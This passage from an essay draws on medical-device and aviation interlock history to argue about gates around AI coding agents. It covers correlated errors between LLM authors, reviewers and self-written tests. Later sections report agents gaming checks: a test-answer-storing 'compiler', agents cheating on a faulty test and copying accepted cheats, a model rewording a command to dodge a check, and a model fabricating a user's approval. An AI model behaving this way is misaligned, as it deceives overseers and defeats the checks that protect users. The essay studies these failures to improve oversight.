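In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers interpret the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, also has flight envelope protection, which keeps the pilot's commands from taking the plane outside safe limits. This works like a non-learned gate around an AI agent, except that the commands come from a human pilot.

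The designers of Airbus's fly-by-wire system did not trust any one computer. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains that each computer has a command channel that does the work and a monitoring channel with different software. If the two channels' results differ significantly, relays disconnect the computer and another takes over. The system also uses two types of computer with different software, and the secondary type is simpler. On one A320 flight, both primary computers failed from overheating after the air conditioning broke down. The paper cites this as one of two cases in which having a second type helped.

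Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control for aircraft with these protections than for the previous generation. The protected aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. The gap is too large to dismiss, although this is the manufacturer's own analysis and newer aircraft differ in other ways.

The system still depends on every update being safe. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost altitude, and several people went to hospital. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, attributes the problem to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced in one onboard computer. A month later Airbus recalled 6,000 jets. The National (2025) reported that airlines could fix about two-thirds of them by reverting to the earlier software. Within three days fewer than 100 still needed work, according to American Machinist's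 *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets* (2025). A revert can evidently be fast even in aviation, but this one came after people had been hurt.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the opposite case. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when it calculated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* recounts that MCAS relied on a single sensor, and that in two crashes a faulty reading made it force the plane down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. The software apparently did what its designers had specified for the reading it received, which fits Leveson's claim about requirements.

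A House committee's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX blamed organizational and regulatory failings as well as the sensor. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the people representing the regulator, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. The remedy was both technical and regulatory. World of Aviation reports that MCAS must now read two sensors, and the committee's chairman was also drafting a law to overhaul certification.

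### What the successful systems had in common

The railway and Airbus systems both compare results from more than one channel, and developers built each to its industry's strictest safety level. Airbus also uses diverse software, which protects against shared design errors better than voting between identical programs.

The 737 MAX was certified, as the successes were, so certification is not enough unless the certifier can refuse it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, addresses this by requiring two kinds of independence. A control system not built to a safety standard must be separate from the system that protects against it. The people who assess the protection must be more independent as the stakes rise, and at the highest level they must come from a different organisation.

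These cases weaken the argument for hardware much more than the argument for gates. Railways moved the interlock into software but kept it in a dedicated system, separate from the signaller who requests a route, whereas AECL moved its interlocks into the same program they were supposed to guard against. The railway separation is incomplete because a modern interlocking both sets and checks the route, so a fault in it can cause a collision even if the signaller makes no mistake. None of these successes are evidence for learned gates, because the protection in each follows explicit rules.

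### The investigators still want interlocks

One of the lessons Leveson and Turner draw is "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control", and Leveson repeated in 2017 that both the system and the software need protection against software errors. People who prefer to focus on culture and process therefore cannot cite Leveson and Turner as opponents of interlocks.

In a later paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) list "interlocks of various kinds" among the most effective ways to make a system safe, along with removing hazards and simplifying designs. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive. Added safety devices can even cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked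 the coolant, and part of the core melted. Even so, Dulac, Marais and Leveson point out that a ship needs lifeboats even if nobody can predict every way it might sink.

The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Better management might have protected the later patients, but following up incidents could not have helped the first one. A working interlock would have protected every patient from the faults it covered, even while AECL denied that those faults existed.

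### How much one series of accidents can prove

People remember the Therac-25 because its failures were so severe. Leveson and Turner noted in 1993 that software was replacing interlocks in aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Most of those replacements never became famous. Measuring how dangerous the practice is would require counting all of them, including those that hurt nobody.

Dulac and colleagues say that accident rates are the proper way to compare safety. Eleven Therac-25s could have run for at most about 46 machine-years between late 1982 and January 1987, so there was at least one accident every eight machine-years. Short's signalling equipment ran for about 81,000 years without one. The hazards are very different, but a gap that large suggests how AECL built and managed its machine mattered more than the mere use of software for protection.

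One case can refute a general claim, such as the belief that a long record without accidents makes software safe, but it is not enough to show how often removing a gate leads to disaster.

The organisational explanation has the same problem. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson found very similar factors, including complacency, unclear responsibility and poor communication, in several accidents. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to AECL, but she studied only failures. Many organisations that have never had an accident are probably complacent and communicate badly too, and an investigator who looks for such faults after an accident will nearly always find some.

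The evidence about interlocks is narrower than the evidence about AECL's management but better controlled, because the Therac-20 had the same editing fault, had hardware interlocks, and hurt nobody. No similar comparison exists for management, because no other company sold the same machine and followed up every complaint.

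## Whether the gate fails independently of the agent

The Therac-20's circuits stopped the editing fault because they did not rely on the program that contained it. A gate around a coding agent needs the same independence. A fixed written rule does not guarantee this, because the agent may have written the rule or be able to switch it off.

### Four ways a gate can depend on the author

A gate and the agent it checks can share a mechanism, a writer or a source of information, and the agent may also be able to change the gate. Any of these four links adds to the common-cause term in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, and the Therac-25 had examples of all of them.

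Leveson and Turner describe how one computer both moved the Therac-25's turntable and checked its position, so a single fault could defeat both functions. Leveson noted in 2017 that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so a physical backup does not always avoid this problem. At Bashi AI on 1 October, a single script both read the test results and carried out the merge.

One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, including its safety checks. Someone who overlooks a hazard when writing the controls will probably overlook it again when writing the check. According to Lopopolo, Codex wrote the application, tests, linters and test system configuration for an OpenAI product with no hand-written code.

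The Therac-25 also had a cross-check that lost its independence when AECL made it more convenient. The operator set the field size and the machine's angle by hand in the treatment room, then typed the values again at the console, and the program allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. AECL later let operators copy the treatment-room values by pressing the return key. When they did, the program compared the values with copies of themselves, so a mistake made in the room would pass the check. Tests have the same weakness when an agent derives them from its own code instead of from the original task.

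The Therac-25's program let operators change the limits that its interlocks used. The nearest equivalent at Bashi AI was the script that set the number of required approvals to zero.

A team can find shared mechanisms and excessive permissions by inspecting its pipeline. Shared misunderstandings are harder to see, and most of the research on independence concerns them.

### What a shared misunderstanding costs

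Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and a reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes. If the reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the author's mistakes, the share of changes that are harmful and get through is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that the author and reviewer share a misunderstanding in half of the harmful cases. The reviewer misses 80% of those and still misses 10% of the rest. The share becomes

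0.01 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0045, or 4.5 in 1,000.

The reviewer's miss rate on this author's changes is 45%. A team that tested the reviewer on other people's bugs might measure 10% and not notice the problem.

The team could respond by adding a second reviewer of the same kind, or by adding a cruder check whose misses are unrelated to anyone's misunderstanding:

| Gates | Harmful changes that get through, per 1,000 changes |
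|---|---|
| One reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes | 1 |
| One reviewer that shares the author's misunderstandings | 4.5 |
| Two reviewers that share them | 3.25 |
| One reviewer that shares them, plus an unrelated check that misses half of all harmful changes | 2.25 |

The crude check helps more than the second reviewer, although it is nominally five times worse. The figure for two reviewers is also optimistic, because it leaves out any other reason they might miss the same changes. These numbers are invented, so the practical question is how much authors and checkers actually share.

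### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Two versions can also act as a gate, as on railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, where signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both designs rely on separately written programs rarely making the same mistake.

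*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Leveson later investigated the Therac-25. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

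Twenty-three of the versions were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed together.

Similar teaching does not seem to explain this, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of these faults. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle between them can be zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

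About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students' lists of the hardest parts were surprisingly similar. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result came from one problem. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

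### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced.

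More than half of the 48 versions never failed in a million tests. On 429 inputs, two or more versions failed, which is 3.7 times the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. For the students' versions, the ratio was about ten.

This comparison understates how much the agents' failures overlapped, because it counts each input once no matter how many versions failed on it. The published totals are almost exactly what would result if about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. No more than eight of the students' versions failed on any one input.

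The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code written with tools from several developers. No version written with Codex failed on any input.

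Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor version, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-version average. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. If 18 of the 48 versions had it, a random version would have it 37.5% of the time, and at least two of a random group of three would have it 31% of the time, enough to outvote a correct third version. Comparing versions works well against a mistake that only one of them makes, but an AI reviewer that makes the same mistake as the code's author will approve it.

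### Twelve models on 224 problems

Results from one specification may not hold for code in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems in the style of programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions to each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

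They scored how much each pair of solutions failed together. If one solution fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, chance alone gives an average of

F₁ × F₂ / T

shared failures. The score is the number of shared failures minus this average, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if two solutions each fail three of ten tests, chance predicts 0.9 shared failures with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3. A score of zero means that the failures overlap no more than chance predicts.

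The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that difference comes from the method, since the highest possible score is 3 with 10 tests but about 4.4 with 20. Even so, failures were strongly correlated, and two solutions by the same model shared more failures than two by different models.

The researchers also measured how much voting helped. On average, 88% of single solutions passed every test, compared with 90% of groups of three and 91% of groups of five. The table shows the share of the improvement expected under independence that groups of three achieved:

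| What the group varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models therefore produced the largest gain, and rewording the prompt produced almost none. This matters for teams that run one model as several reviewers, such as a "security reviewer" and a "performance reviewer", because those reviewers differ mainly in their prompts. Even groups with different models achieved less than half of the possible gain, and groups of five did no better than groups of three by this measure.

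The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, also beat every combination. It passed every test 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the strongest pair of models. For a team choosing between a better author and more checkers, more checkers may not be the better choice.

Failures can also look more independent than they are. On one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. A team that sees two reviewers flag different bugs could easily overestimate how differently the reviewers reason.

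Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they left out problems that models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. They think failures would be no more independent in real software, because its specifications are vaguer.

### Reviewers from different developers

Both experiments compared authors with other authors, but a reviewer might notice a mistake that it would have made as an author. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%.

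The difference may not come from independence. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study was also small, only a third of the material was code, and Song could not verify the records of Claude's reviews. Because the errors were planted, the experiment could not show whether Claude overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

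Stronger models might fail in either more similar or less similar ways. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, strong models had more distinctive failures than weak ones. But Song cites an analysis of more than 350 LLMs, mostly on multiple-choice questions, in which more accurate models made more similar errors.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but concedes that a reviewing agent from the same model family as the coding agent may miss the vulnerabilities that family tends to write. It proposes requiring agreement among several agents, possibly built on different models. Evidence from code generation suggests that this should help, but that the agents' errors would still be far from independent.

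### Tests and linters that the agent writes

Linters and test suites are non-learned, but those an agent writes can repeat the mistakes in its code. For example, an agent can write code that wrongly includes the delivery charge in a refund, and a test that expects the same amount. The test then passes without any attempt by the model to game it.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect. Five models wrote solutions to programming tasks. For each task, the researchers chose the hardest-to-detect fault among the faulty solutions that passed at least half of the reference tests. The models' tests caught about 14% of these faults when the models had already written the faulty code, compared with 25% when they wrote the tests first. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

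When a model writes the tests before the code, it cannot copy its expectations from the code. But the same model still writes both, and even these tests missed three-quarters of the faults. This is partly because the chosen faults were difficult, but a model that misreads a task once may also misread it the same way again.

Tests for existing code have the same problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted a test as effective if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected version. Only about 3% of the tests that models generated from buggy code were effective, and many of the others asserted the buggy behaviour as correct. An agent asked to "add tests" to an old program may therefore write tests that fail when someone fixes a bug.

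A short linter is easier to trust than a large test suite if a person chose the rule it enforces. Suppose an engineer decides that no code outside the payments folder may read card numbers. An agent can write the linter, and the engineer can test it on a few changes it should reject. Any misunderstanding by the agent could then affect only how the linter applies the rule. If the agent also decides which rules the project needs, nobody may notice the missing ones.

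### Separate ownership, credentials and specifications

Teams cannot simply measure whether their gates fail independently of their agents, at least for the worst kinds of damage. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. A team with 10,000 changes could tell the two cases in the worked example apart if someone eventually identified every harmful change that got through, because there would be 10 in one case and 45 in the other. But if only one change in 100,000 would destroy a database, the team would probably have no cases to study, so it would have to judge independence from how it built the gate.

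Separate credentials are the easiest part to get right because a team can test them by logging in as the agent and trying to change the gate. The test should cover every way to change or bypass the gate. Lopopolo's list of what Codex wrote includes release tools and scripts that manage the repository, and a change to either could bypass the gate even if the gate's own settings are locked.

Under separate ownership, people who are not responsible for the agent's output decide what the gate checks and approve changes to it. This makes it less likely that someone will weaken the gate to get a code change through. It protects less against shared misunderstandings, since students at two universities who never discussed the problem still made the same mistakes.

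In its safety analysis after the accidents, AECL gave no credit for software that might have limited the harm from a hazard caused by other software. Leveson and Turner thought this reasonable and conservative. A software team could usefully apply the same rule by giving a gate no credit for catching an agent's mistakes if the same model wrote both the gate and the code it checks. This would undervalue some useful tests, but it would stop the team from counting ten checks written by one model as ten independent safeguards.

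A separate specification is probably the most valuable of the three. The gate's rule should come from the damage the team wants to prevent, not from a rewording of the task. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written them all, so their independence was "syntactic only".

A gate's rule can also be much simpler than the agent's task. In the experiments with N-version programming, every version had to solve the same difficult problem, so they could all go wrong in the same places. A gate can avoid this by checking something simpler, as the Therac-20's circuits did when they monitored the scanning of the beam regardless of what the operator had meant to type. Similarly, a gate that blocks the deletion of a database table unless a recent backup exists checks only for the backup, so the check does not depend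 on the agent having understood the task correctly.

The gate can still share an assumption about the world with the agent. If the agent and whoever wrote the gate's rule both believe that the backups work, but nobody has ever tried to restore one, the gate will let a deletion through.

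## Deterministic faults in a machine and variable errors by an AI author

Even an independent gate has to deal with the errors the code's author actually makes, and a coding agent seems to err very differently from the Therac-25. The machine's faults were deterministic, so the same conditions always produced the same wrong result. They were rare and baffling, but once Hager had worked out the timing at Tyler, engineers could repeat the error at will and check that a repair had removed it. An LLM can write different code each time it gets the same request, and a model update can change which mistakes it tends to make. Critics of the comparison can therefore argue that a machine with a few fixed faults offers little guidance about an author whose faults keep changing.

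### Why the same request gives different code

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of asking an LLM to add error handling to a function. The model might catch exceptions, validate the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and it could do something different the next time. Unlike a compiler, which has to preserve a program's meaning when translating it into instructions for the processor, an LLM comes with no guarantee that it will preserve meaning.

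Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, yet the output can still vary. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which explains that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order of some calculations. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can change the last digits of a result and occasionally change which token is chosen. The lab published code to address this, so companies could in principle make an LLM's output repeatable. A repeatable LLM reviewer would still be a learned gate because nobody could read the rule it applies.

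Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents built on three open models ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. Results varied even at temperature zero, and runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the generated text. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five, so its success depended partly on luck for about 37% of the tasks.

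Model updates also change the errors. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessors but accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A team that had tuned its checks to the old model's errors might have to retune them.

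However, an LLM's mistakes probably vary less than its wording. Trail of Bits asked models from three companies to translate into Python a one-line C function that adds one to an integer. All three gave the same answer and missed the same difference between the languages. In C, the result is undefined if it exceeds the largest value the computer can store, while Python produces a bigger number. Like the circle mistake that many agents made in Ron and colleagues' experiment, this error would probably recur across several fresh attempts.

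The Therac-25 was also less predictable in use than "deterministic" suggests. If an operator at Yakima gave the "set" command at a random moment, there was about a 1 in 256 chance that the machine would skip the turntable check. For the patient, this was no different from a random failure, but the fault's being deterministic mattered later, when engineers had to find the cause.

### The author varies but the merged code does not

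The Therac-25's programmer was a variable author too. On another day, he might have set Class3 to a fixed value instead of adding one to it. An AI coding agent is therefore most comparable to AECL's programmer, and the code it writes to the Therac-25's program. Sampling ends when the agent finishes writing, and the merged code then has faults of the same kind as the Therac-25's.

*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes an error an LLM made while refactoring a program (reorganising its code without changing what it does). While moving a block of code from one file to another, the LLM changed "break", which ends a loop, to "continue", which goes on to the loop's next round. The change turned a statement that logged an error into an infinite loop, and the system crashed.

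Another run of the same request might well have copied the word correctly. But once the wrong word was in the program, the same error would trigger the same loop every time. Engineers could reproduce the crash, find the line and confirm the repair, much as they did after Tyler. The fault was also in code that runs only after something else has gone wrong, where ordinary use is least likely to reveal it.

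Schneier calls this a failure of processing integrity. He thinks particular patches could prevent this exact failure, but that the larger problem is much harder to solve. According to a reader's comment on the post, the tool's developer responded by letting the AI copy and paste code. A team could also add a gate that compares every moved block with the original and rejects any difference. It would work even if nobody knew why LLMs sometimes miscopy, but it would protect only code that was meant to stay the same.

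When AECL corrected the counter, it removed that fault from every machine that received the new program. Changing "continue" back to "break" also fixes that one error, but the LLM remains as likely as before to miscopy something else. Leveson and Turner's warning that "there is always another software bug" is even more relevant to an LLM that keeps writing new code.

Agents can also change code again after it is merged. The Therac-25's faults remained in use for years, long enough for the conditions that triggered them to occur. At Anthropic's peak rate of one merge every three seconds, an agent may have rewritten the faulty lines before anyone investigates. This can limit the harm from one fault, but each rewrite may introduce another. Version control keeps the old revisions, so engineers can rerun the exact code that failed if they also recorded its inputs.

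Sometimes an agent can do damage directly, without a fixed program in between. An agent with access to a live database can delete records by running a command, and some products call an LLM every time a customer uses them. In these cases the sampling happens while the system is running, so a check at merge comes too early, and the gate has to examine each action.

### What repeated attempts do

An agent whose change fails a gate can submit another within minutes. If the gate lets through a share m of harmful changes, the chance that at least one of n harmful changes gets through is

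1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

For a gate that passes 2% of them, 20 attempts give

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

so a gate that stops 98% of harmful changes fails about one time in three. After 35 attempts, failure is more likely than not.

The formula assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the same mix of harmful changes, unaffected by earlier rejections. Attempts at the same task are usually more alike than independent draws would be, which lowers the figure. The agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks in one attempt would have solved 88% within five if every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved only 52.9%, because it failed at some tasks nearly every time. Similarly, the 2% of harmful changes that a gate misses might all be of one unusual kind that its rule does not cover. If a task never leads the agent to make that kind of change,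 20 attempts are no more likely than one to get a harmful change past the gate.

An agent's successive attempts at the same task can get very different verdicts from scanners whose rules never change. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write short Python programs for 26 requests, revise them after a review by another LLM, and submit the results to two non-learned security scanners. He repeated this ten times for each model under each of two feedback methods. On average, all ten verdicts matched for only about eight of the 26 requests. Because the scanners' rules were fixed, the differences must have come from the code. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions also introduced at least one type of security finding that the earlier code did not have, so a second attempt can be harmful in a new way.

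An agent gains nothing by resubmitting an identical change to a fixed rule, which returns the same verdict, but a reviewer that samples its verdict may reject the change once and approve it later. *VeeReview* (2026) tested this by having one fairly small open model score the same 19 pull requests three times each. All three runs gave the same complete verdict for only a third of them, and the overall score differed by at least a full point for ten of the 19. The sample is small and larger models may be more consistent, but a developer who asked this model again would often have got a different answer.

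The table assumes that the agent cannot change the gate. It also assumes that the agent does not learn from rejections, except in the last row, where it can learn from them without limit.

| What the agent submits | Gate | Chance of passing in 1 attempt | Chance of passing in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new harmful change each time | Fixed rule that misses 2% of such changes | 2% | 33% |
| One harmful change, repeated | The same fixed rule | 2% | 2% |
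| One harmful change, repeated | Sampled reviewer that approves it 2% of the time | 2% | 33% |
| Any harmful changes at all | Fixed rule with a 2% chance of having any flaw | At most 2% | At most 2% |

The last row follows from Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning about a simple channel that may be perfect. A perfect gate stops every dangerous change, so persistence cannot raise the chance of failure above the chance that the gate has a flaw. In the earlier example, their bound on the chance of failure rises from one in 2,000 towards one in 20, but no further, because an agent that keeps trying will eventually make a dangerous change. By contrast, a learned reviewer that misses 5% of fresh harmful changes would let through at least one of 20 about 64% of the time. Persistent authors therefore strengthen the case for rules simple enough to be flawless. They also make a flawed rule more dangerous,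 because a change that exploits the flaw will pass every time, whichever agent submits it.

Teams can limit what an agent gains by retrying. They can store the verdict for each exact revision, though the agent could get a new verdict by renaming one variable. They can also cap the number of attempts, as OpenAI does by interrupting an agent after three refusals in a row. At a 2% miss rate per attempt, the chance that a bad change gets through is 6% over three attempts, compared with 33% over twenty.

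Randomness can also strengthen a gate. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that one model reviewing the same changes five times noticed different problems each time, and it proposes combining several reviews into one report. If a reviewer approves a particular harmful change half the time, requiring five independent approvals cuts its chance of passing to about 3%, but also produces more false alarms. A test that fails intermittently weakens the gate if a team reruns it until it passes, because the agent gets extra attempts at what should be a fixed rule.

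### Authors that adapt to the check

The arithmetic so far is based on independent attempts, but coding agents read error messages and revise their work. Usually this is what the team wants. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, blocked agents often then completed the task safely. But an agent can also keep revising until its work passes the check without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The Therac-25's program could not detect a new interlock and look for a way around it.

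Reward hacking is hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. Surikov found that security findings fell by 42% when the model received only another LLM's review, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings. The same scanners measured both reductions, so the extra reduction could reflect safer code or code that better avoids the patterns those scanners look for.

Trail of Bits describes an innocent mistake by Claude. Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, crashed on one developer's computer. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but also left the tool with no output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the computer treated as the same name. A gate that checked only for crashes would have passed the change, but the existing tests failed.

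*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading visible tests can be. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might also group the results and filter the groups.

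Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap also widened with program size. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs did worse, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had eliminated them.

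One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it may be ordinary failure to make features work together. Either way, the tests overstate the quality of the code, so the distinction matters little for a team that merges whatever passes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) distinguished cheating from incompetence more clearly. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar group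 that wasn't told this. In a real pipeline, most agents can work out that passing the tests leads to a merge.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. But one accepted cheat in the shared record raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model tested, to 96%. A gate that wrongly accepts one change can therefore make the next harmful change more likely, so the attempts are no longer independent.

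Anthropic screened training episodes for attempts to cheat by obtaining answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large set of coding environments, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for the models Anthropic compared. Anthropic cautions that attempt rates depend heavily on the environment and that context often determines whether the behaviour is bad. The rates in everyday use may also be very different from those in training.

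Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project during the test, and a human maintainer refused it.

Not all of this evidence favours non-learned gates. In Vaid's experiments, the faulty test, a fixed rule, accepted the cheats, while an AI reviewer approved only one of 172. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, the model reworded a command so that a malfunctioning fixed check would not recognise it, but Claude Code's automatic mode, which uses a learned classifier, blocked the command. An AI reviewer can sometimes notice when code follows the letter of a rule but misses its purpose.

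But the AI reviewer's rejections did not stop the cheating. Of 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected in the record, 59 still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may learn a method from the record as well as take it as permission. Warnings from honest agents helped more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. A team might therefore do better to repair a faulty test and tell its agents about the fault than to rely on rejecting each bad change.

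### Limiting the damage whatever the cause

Supporters of interlocks can reply, as the FDA reasoned about the Therac-25, that nobody needs to know how a failure arose if a gate limits its consequences. Leveson and Turner point out that hardware usually fails in fewer ways than software, so its failures are easier to guard against. An agent can fail in even more ways than conventional software, so guarding against harmful results is more practical than listing their causes.

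This reply is convincing for variable errors. A rule that blocks deletions until a separate system has restored a recent backup works equally well whether the agent misread the task, miscopied a word or sampled a bad token by chance. The rule also stays useful when a new model makes different kinds of errors.

An agent that adapts is harder to contain, because it may find a way to satisfy the gate and still cause the damage. The gate's reliability depends largely on who supplies its evidence. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot write to, just as the test results have to come from the test system. A stricter rule about the wording of approvals would not have helped.

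The gate also has to cover every route to the damage. A rule against deleting a database table does nothing if the agent empties the table row by row, and a limit of 1,000 deletions per change allows 20,000 deletions in 20 changes. Even a program that cannot adapt can get past a safeguard that covers only some routes. In the Therac-25, no ion chamber was in the beam when the turntable was in the field-light position. An agent under pressure to finish a task may search for such gaps. Removing its permission to delete data closes many of them, and a limit on total deletions per day is harder to evade than a limit on each change.

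Some harmful changes have no measurable effect when they are merged. An agent could weaken a login check without deleting data or exceeding a limit, and the damage would begin only when an attacker exploited the weakness. A gate on consequences would then have to act while the software was running, or the team would have to recognise the danger in the code.

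## What a merge gate can measure and which damage can be undone

A gate can limit damage of unknown cause only if it can measure the damage or something close to it. The single-pulse shutdown, which AECL added under pressure from the FDA, could do this with a fairly simple circuit. Measuring damage is harder for a merge gate because it acts before the code has done anything.

### Why the shutdown could be simple

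Three facts about the Therac-25 made a simple circuit possible:

- The harm came from one physical quantity, radiation, which sensors could measure pulse by pulse.
- Engineers could set a limit, because no correct treatment would produce so high a signal at the ion chambers.
- Turning the beam off was safe. The patient lost part of a treatment, which the clinic could finish later.

Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It could cover so many because it responded to the pulse regardless of the cause.

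Even this circuit measured radiation indirectly, through the ion chambers that had saturated at Tyler, so the limit had to be low enough for a saturated chamber's reading to exceed it.

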